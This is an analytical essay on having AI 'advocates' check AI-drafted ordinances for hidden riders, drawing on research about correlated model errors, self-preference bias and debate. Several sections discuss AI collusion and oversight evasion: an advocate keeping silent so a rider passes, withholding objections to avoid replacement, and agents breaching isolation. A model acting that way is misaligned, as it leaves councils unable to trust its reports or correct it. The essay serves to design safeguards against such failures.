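Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjective questions in an earlier paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They first recorded which side of a question each model favoured, then described a judge who held the opposite view and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured, but their arguments for the other side got higher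 quality ratings in direct comparisons.

An advocate is assigned its side, but the same tendency could soften its objections if it were told what the council wanted to hear. The simplest precaution is to withhold that information. The other finding resembles the advantage of sincere dissent among people, though a model's leaning is only a pattern in its answers. It also means that an advocate may argue less persuasively against drafts its model leans towards. A city could test for this by asking the model for its verdict on several old ordinances, then comparing how many planted faults it finds in those it rated favourably and those it rated unfavourably.

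*Can AI agents make law?* studied AI-written constitutions in 40 sessions. In each session, one model played a cast of characters who proposed and debated articles for a community of AI agents. A secretary, played by the same model, drafted the text, and the other characters voted on each clause separately, as the reviewer does when a proposal is unbundled. Half of the sessions included an appointed opponent called the "Hegemon", an authoritarian meant to clash with everyone else.

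The Hegemon voted against 94% of clauses when GLM-4.5-Air played it, and against none when Mistral Small or Elephant Alpha did. Those two models' Hegemons had made cooperative proposals before the debate began, so they had never taken up the role, rather than giving in to pressure from the other characters. A city could miss this failure, because a model that never objects looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Occasionally giving the advocate an obviously bad clause would reveal the failure.

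Even where the Hegemon fought, the constitutions covered the same themes as those written without it. It had only one vote in six, which can't defeat a clause. But the similarity in themes is weak evidence that opposition achieves nothing, because the Hegemon was pursuing its own agenda rather than looking for faults, and a good assembly should have resisted it. Counting themes would also miss the kind of change that matters most here. A single reworded definition can turn a scooter permit into a bicycle permit without changing any clause's theme.

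The timing of the debate may have mattered more. The characters argued about proposals and summaries, the secretary then wrote the constitution, and the vote followed at once, so nobody could criticise the actual wording and get it changed. As a result, a number of clauses sounded impressive but were empty. Of 86 clauses that dealt with shutting down an agent, 27 promised due process or something like it without naming anyone to provide it. An advocate should work between the draft and the vote, the only time when it can easily ask "Who decides?" and the wording can easily be fixed.

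The order of speaking also mattered. One character supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, compared with around 15% for most of the others, apparently because its file came first in the alphabet. The secretary also misreported some votes. An advocate and a sponsor should therefore take turns going first, and if an AI system summarises their exchange, someone should check the summary against the originals.

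### A direct test

None of these experiments gave people a real draft and asked them to find what was wrong with it. Researchers could test this directly by planting riders in a draft. They would then know which clauses reviewers should find, even though the reviewers would still disagree about whether the policy was wise.

Researchers could start with recent local ordinances, too new to be in any model's training data, and have one AI model redraft each in about 40 clauses. In half of the drafts, the same model would add two riders on the researchers' instructions. The riders should vary in how hard they are to spot. Some would be plainly unrelated to the ordinance's purpose, some would be hidden in a definition, and some would take effect only through two clauses together. The other drafts would have no riders, so reviewers couldn't assume that every draft contained one. Each reviewer would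 read four drafts, with four riders and 156 other clauses between them, and decide whether to keep each clause, remove it or ask the sponsor about it.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to get one of the following:

- no help
- a neutral summary
- a critique from a fresh copy of the drafting model, which may approve the draft
- a case against the draft from another developer's model

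All the documents should be one page long, because otherwise a win for the advocate might only show that more claims persuade more people.

The last two groups differ in two ways, so if the independent advocate did better, the reason might be that it came from another developer or that it had to object. Two more groups would separate these explanations, one with an advocate from the drafting model and one with an independent critic free to approve.

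The test should measure riders caught, sound clauses rejected and time spent. A panel could decide in advance which of the original clauses clearly serve the policy's purpose, and count only those as sound. Some reviewers will reject sound clauses because they dislike the policy. Since reviewers are randomly assigned a kind of help, these people should be about equally common in every group, and any extra rejections in the advocate's group would be due to the advocate.

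Counting only the riders caught could favour the wrong system. Suppose reviewers with no help catch 1.2 of the four riders and reject 8 sound clauses. With a critic they catch 2.0 and reject 10, and with an advocate they catch 2.6 and reject 18. If each rider does 6 points of harm and each sound clause is worth 1 point, the critic improves the result by 2.8 points, while the advocate makes it worse by 1.6 despite catching the most riders. If riders did twice as much harm, the critic would improve the result by 7.6 points and the advocate by 6.8. The researchers should therefore publish separate scores for riders caught and sound clauses rejected, so that each city can apply its own weights.

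The number of reviewers needed depends on the difference researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% of riders caught, each group would need about 37 reviewers, if some are moderately better at the task than others. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, which might be all that an independent model adds over a copy of the drafter, each group would need about 155. Few researchers could recruit that many city lawyers, but they could run the large comparison with law students and repeat it on a smaller scale with council staff.

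In a second round, the researchers should let the sponsor reply and should add one false objection to some of the advocate's pages. If reviewers accept the false objection as readily as the true ones, the advocate is persuading them without informing them. The researchers could also have reviewers vote in groups of seven after reading alone, since a rider that one member spots may still pass if the other six don't listen.

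## When drafter and advocate collude or share errors

Suppose the advocate reads the scooter ordinance and doesn't mention that clauses 5 and 8 together let the city sell customers' trip records. It may have failed to connect clause 8 with section 40 of the city code, just as the drafter did. It may have learned in training that this kind of objection isn't rewarded. Or it may have understood the clauses and kept quiet so that they would pass.

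The council gets no warning in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. If the drafter and advocate share errors, the council needs an advocate that makes different mistakes. If the advocate has learned to be lenient, its training rewards need to change. If the advocate is colluding, it can already find the rider, so the council has to make reporting more attractive than staying silent.

A city could partly tell collusion from shared errors by putting the same rider into drafts by several models. An advocate that misses the rider every time probably can't recognise it, while one that misses it only in the usual drafter's text is favouring that drafter. A colluding advocate could still pass if it could tell a test from a real vote.

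### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose the drafter checks its own text for accidental riders, the advocate checks it too, and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of riders get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, 12% get past both. The share that gets past both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation.

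| Correlation | Riders that both miss | Share of the drafter's misses that the advocate catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 40% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 35% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a council because any accidental riders left in the draft are ones the drafter overlooked. An advocate that finds 80% of riders in general may find only 40% of these.

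### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

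Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, whoever made them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

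Shared errors can distort a model's judgement of another model's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge is likely to miss a mistake it would have made itself, and an advocate could miss a drafter's mistake for the same reason.

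These studies mostly measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, but the rider arithmetic depends on how often both models fail on the same item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for AI judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model (a model anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07.

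A weaker advocate may let fewer riders through than a stronger one if its errors overlap less with the drafter's. Suppose a small model misses 35% of riders and its misses have a correlation of 0.07 with the drafter's. About 8% of riders would get past both the drafter and the advocate, compared with 13% if the advocate were a leading model that misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.56. The small model would probably raise more false alarms, and nobody has measured these correlations on riders. Still, a city could be making a mistake if it automatically bought the most capable advocate.

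Training a second copy of a model separately seems to help less than using a different model. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges that were trained from the same Qwen model and differed only in random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but fewer on another.

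*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't by itself support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote gets it wrong. A council that collected every objection from 15 advocates would probably have most of the true ones, but it would still have to work out which they were.

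The main AI debate experiments described earlier, including those by Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, used the same model for both sides, so we can't tell from them how much a rival developer's model would add. In the Elasky experiments, the critic models still rejected roughly half or more of the wrong solutions, so a model can catch many mistakes made by a copy of itself, at least in code and logic.

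### Models that favour their own work

An advocate built on the drafter's model might also rate the draft too highly because it resembles what the advocate would have written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models showed this bias, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was almost three places.

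Models also favored answers from their own family, ranking them 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but the two figures together imply that a model ranks an answer from another model in its family about 1.2 places higher than outsiders do, and its own about 1.4 places higher. If so, an advocate from the same developer as the drafter is almost as partial as a copy of the drafter.

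Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so some models may have been right to rank their own answers highly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for apparent self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem also can't recognise a wrong solution to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer without favouring it as its own. To test this, they replaced the judging model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose the replacement about as readily, and only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

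On a set of reading questions, a small Qwen model preferred its own wrong answer 30% of the time, but it preferred other models' wrong answers even more often. The Gemma model still clearly preferred its own work. For a council, a confused advocate is as bad as a biased one, but the remedy for confusion is a more capable advocate.

Hiding the drafter's name is easy, but it may not reduce bias much. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, the bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The models were apparently responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used. But when Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, self-preference disappeared if the models didn't know whose selection they were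 judging. Labelling a selection as the judge's own or as another's moved the score up or down, whether or not the label was true.

The different tasks could explain the disagreement, because a draft law carries a writing style and a selection doesn't. A city can't safely disguise that style by having another model reword the draft, since a changed word could change the law. It can at least avoid telling the advocate who wrote the draft. Labelling the draft as a rival system's work might make the advocate harsher, but probably towards sound clauses as well as riders.

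Models can also pass on traits through training data. In "subliminal learning" experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats generated number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started as the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so it may be less general than it first seemed.

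If a developer makes an advocate by training the drafter's base model on the drafter's own texts, the advocate may learn how bills look but also pick up the drafter's tendencies, possibly including a tolerance for vague exemptions. A city should ask what model the advocate started from and whether its training included another model's output, because two products from different companies may be built on the same open-weight model.

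### How an advocate learns to go easy

A developer can also make an advocate lenient without intending to. Suppose it trains the advocate on ratings from council staff, who give a point for each rider it finds and deduct a point for each false alarm. In the earlier example of a 200-clause bill, the advocate raised about 2.7 correct flags and 9.85 false ones. It would score about −7 for raising those flags and 0 for raising none. Unless staff give finding a rider more than about 3.6 times the weight of a false alarm, training will push the advocate towards raising no flags.

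If the developer then trains the drafter against this advocate, each system comes to accommodate the other. The drafter is rewarded when a clause goes unchallenged, so it learns to write whatever the advocate has stopped challenging. Neither system needs a plan or any knowledge of the other. The drafts would seem to be improving to someone reading the results, because the advocate would object to less and less.

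Training can push just as strongly in the other direction, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' critic, so the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. A council should ask what those penalties were, since an advocate trained to please busy staff is wrong for a bill that might contain a serious rider.

### The price of silence

Deliberate collusion is an old problem among people. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole models an owner who hires a worker and a supervisor. The owner can't tell whether working conditions are good or bad, but the supervisor sometimes gets proof, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. When conditions are good, the worker wants the owner to think they are bad, because the worker can then get more pay or put in less effort for the same output. So the worker offers the supervisor a share of the gain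 to hide the proof.

Suppose a builder could do a job for $80,000 but charges the city $100,000, and only an inspector can prove it. The inspector's silence is worth $20,000 to the builder. If the city pays the inspector $5,000 for the proof, any bribe between $5,000 and $20,000 leaves both the builder and the inspector better off. If the city pays $20,000, no bribe can benefit both. To prevent collusion, a supervisor must therefore earn at least as much from reporting as from staying silent.

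The city can also make bribes less valuable. If the inspector has to hide the money and might go to prison, a dollar in bribes may be worth only 60 cents to him. The builder's largest possible bribe is then worth $12,000 to the inspector, so a reward of $12,000 is enough. Collusion is also less attractive when the worker and supervisor can't hold each other to their bargain. Tirole assumes they can, but in practice they often can't.

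An AI system can't spend a bribe, but it could have other incentives to stay silent about a draft's flaws. If a developer trains both systems on a score that rises when a council adopts the draft, the training directly rewards the advocate for silence. If the same two models swap roles in different cities, each could gain from a shared habit of criticizing the other's drafts less. An advocate might also withhold objections if its training had led it to avoid being replaced and those objections would annoy the people who could replace it.

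Neither system needs to be paid to collude if both favour the same clause. Tirole's rule is then very hard to apply, because nobody knows how to measure what an outcome is worth to an AI system, so the city can't tell whether its reward for reporting is large enough.

Giving the drafter and advocate opposed rewards removes the simplest reason to collude. Kenton and colleagues' generator and critic split a fixed reward, so they could not increase their total reward by cooperating. In another version, the researchers prompted the model to behave in misaligned ways. Training still made its solutions more accurate, and debate did better than training without a critic. This suggests that rewards can overcome bad instructions, though a goal acquired in earlier training could be harder to override.

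### Could rival AI systems collude?

Drexler, who proposed the open agency model, argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can avoid collusion even among extremely capable AI systems, because a conspiracy to deceive fails if one member exposes it. He suggests making exposure more likely by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, limiting what they can communicate and remember, and rewarding those that expose faults.

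Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another, even if people had set them against each other. If he is right, restricting messages between drafter and advocate would not be enough to prevent collusion. But his argument concerns systems well beyond human ability, so it gives a council little reason to expect such coordination from the advocates it can buy now.

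A more immediate difficulty is that a city may be unable to meet Drexler's conditions. The correlation of 0.56 between rival developers' judges suggests that leading models are less diverse than one might expect from their having different developers. Shared mistakes don't prove shared goals, but similar data and training methods could produce both.

Isolation can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents all came from one developer, so the finding does not show that rival developers' systems would cooperate.

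Drexler's argument supports using several advocates much more than it supports using one, because it is strongest when many systems could each expose the plot. With one drafter and one advocate, only the advocate can expose it, and if the advocate keeps quiet, the rider passes.

It also assumes that the person in charge can recognise the truth when one system reveals it. This is easier when the system points out a rider than when it claims that another system's forecast is subtly biased.

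### Which safeguards would help

Using an advocate from a different developer than the drafter's is cheap and removes some of the danger. A single company can no longer train both systems on a score that rewards adoption, and the advocate is less likely to favour the drafter's style. But the city should choose an advocate based on how few mistakes it shares with the drafter, rather than on its brand. It could run the drafter's model and several candidate advocates on the same test riders, then count how many riders each candidate misses that the drafter also misses.

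Adding advocates has quickly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so a few of those "errors" may be defensible readings. But laws also contain ambiguous sentences, and a council would want to hear both readings.

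The same pattern appears in the rider example. Suppose each advocate misses 20% of riders, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Under a common statistical model of overlapping errors (the beta-binomial), the results would be:

| Number of advocates | Riders all miss, if independent | Riders all miss, if correlated at 0.5 | Most false alarms to expect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
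| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 20 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 30 |

The last column assumes that each advocate flags 5% of the bill's 197 harmless clauses and that no two flag the same one. If the advocates' misses are correlated, a third advocate would find on average only 0.1 more riders in a bill with three, and could raise another ten false alarms, so two advocates may be enough for most bills.

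A third advocate helps more against deliberate collusion. A sponsor who wanted to hide a rider would need all three advocates to stay silent, and each would risk another reporting it first. The city could strengthen the incentive to report by giving the whole reward to the first advocate that does. This works only if the advocates compete, and three products from one vendor would have little reason to.

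A reward for confirmed finds follows directly from Tirole's rule, but in setting it the city has to count everything the vendor gains by staying silent. Suppose a vendor earns $50,000 a year for supplying the advocate and $1,000 for each confirmed rider. If reporting a rider that the mayor wants lowers the vendor's chance of renewal by ten percentage points, the report costs it $5,000 on average. The city could raise the reward above $5,000, but taking the renewal decision away from the mayor would be cheaper.

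The reward can also backfire, because a vendor that sold the city both systems would earn more if its drafter wrote more riders for its advocate to find. The city should pay for finds only if a different company supplies the drafter. It should also have someone other than the vendor confirm each find, and charge a small penalty for false alarms. Riders that are discovered years later are harder to deal with, though the city could hold back part of the fee until then.

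Researchers could plant riders to compare kinds of help, and a city could use the same method as a regular audit. With 100 planted riders, the city could estimate an 80% catch rate to within about eight percentage points. If two reviewers each caught 80%, it could also usually tell whether their errors were independent, in which case both would be expected to miss the same 4 riders, or had a correlation of 0.5, in which case the expected number would be 12. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, and their methods need about 100.

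The planted riders must vary, because an average can hide a shared blind spot. When Hossain and colleagues altered a dataset so that one group of judges failed together, the overall correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but their majority verdicts became less reliable. An advocate could similarly catch every misplaced definition and miss every overbroad exemption. A good score also shows only what the advocate does in a test, so the city should make test drafts look like ordinary ones. It should also keep them off the council's real agenda so that the council doesn't pass one by accident.

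Denying the systems a shared memory makes it harder for them to keep track of favours, but it doesn't reduce shared errors or any leniency already in a model's weights. It also means the advocate can't learn from past cases, such as the water superintendent's objection to a similar fee last year. The city could keep those lessons in a file that staff write and both systems can read but not change. Given what METR found, somebody should also check that the systems are actually separate.

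Human spot checks are better at exposing a bad advocate than at stopping a particular rider. If the advocate has missed three riders in a 200-clause bill and a member of staff reads ten clauses at random, the chance of reading at least one of the three is 14%. If the advocate misses three riders in every such bill, that chance rises to 95% over 20 bills. The reader also has to recognise the rider, and Kingsland's superintendent missed the faulty fee in his own field.

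People are useful partly because their mistakes are more varied than the models' mistakes. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Staff could also improve on random sampling by always reading the definitions, exemptions and long contracts, where a single clause can do the most damage.

### Who chooses and pays for the advocate

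All of these safeguards are weaker if the sponsor controls them. A sponsor who picks the advocate can choose a lenient one, give it narrow instructions or leave section 40 out of the documents it receives. The sponsor could then keep the advocate from raising objections without any collusion between the AI systems. In a place like Kingsland, the city manager who wrote the prompts and submitted the ordinances would probably have chosen the advocate as well.

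An experiment with human auditors suggests that this matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

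A state office or an association of cities could run a similar scheme. It would approve several advocates, pay for them from a common fund and assign one or two to each draft at random. Opposition members of a council could write part of the instructions, since they have the strongest reason to want a thorough search. Whoever ran the scheme would also need to repeat the tests whenever a developer updated a model, because the earlier catch rate may not apply to the new version.

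A central office should not give every city the same advocate, because a rider that the advocate missed in one city could then pass in all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of them were probably weak candidates whom any employer would reject, but the result suggests that even different models make some of the same mistakes.

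The choice of advocate also affects what a reviewer can infer when the advocate flags no clause as a rider. The advocate still argues against adoption in that case, as it always does. Suppose 10% of short ordinances contain one rider, and the advocates never flag a rider in an ordinance that has none.

| Who has found no rider | Chance that the ordinance contains one |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 10.0% |
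| One advocate that misses 20% | 2.2% |
| Two such advocates, independent misses | 0.4% |
| Two such advocates, misses correlated at 0.5 | 1.3% |
| One such advocate, with a 50% chance that it keeps quiet whatever it finds | 6.3% |
| One advocate chosen by the sponsor | 8.2% |

The last row covers the case where sponsors with a rider to hide choose an advocate that misses 80% of riders, while honest sponsors use the normal one. The council can then infer almost nothing from the advocate's silence, even though most sponsors are honest and most of the advocates in use are good.
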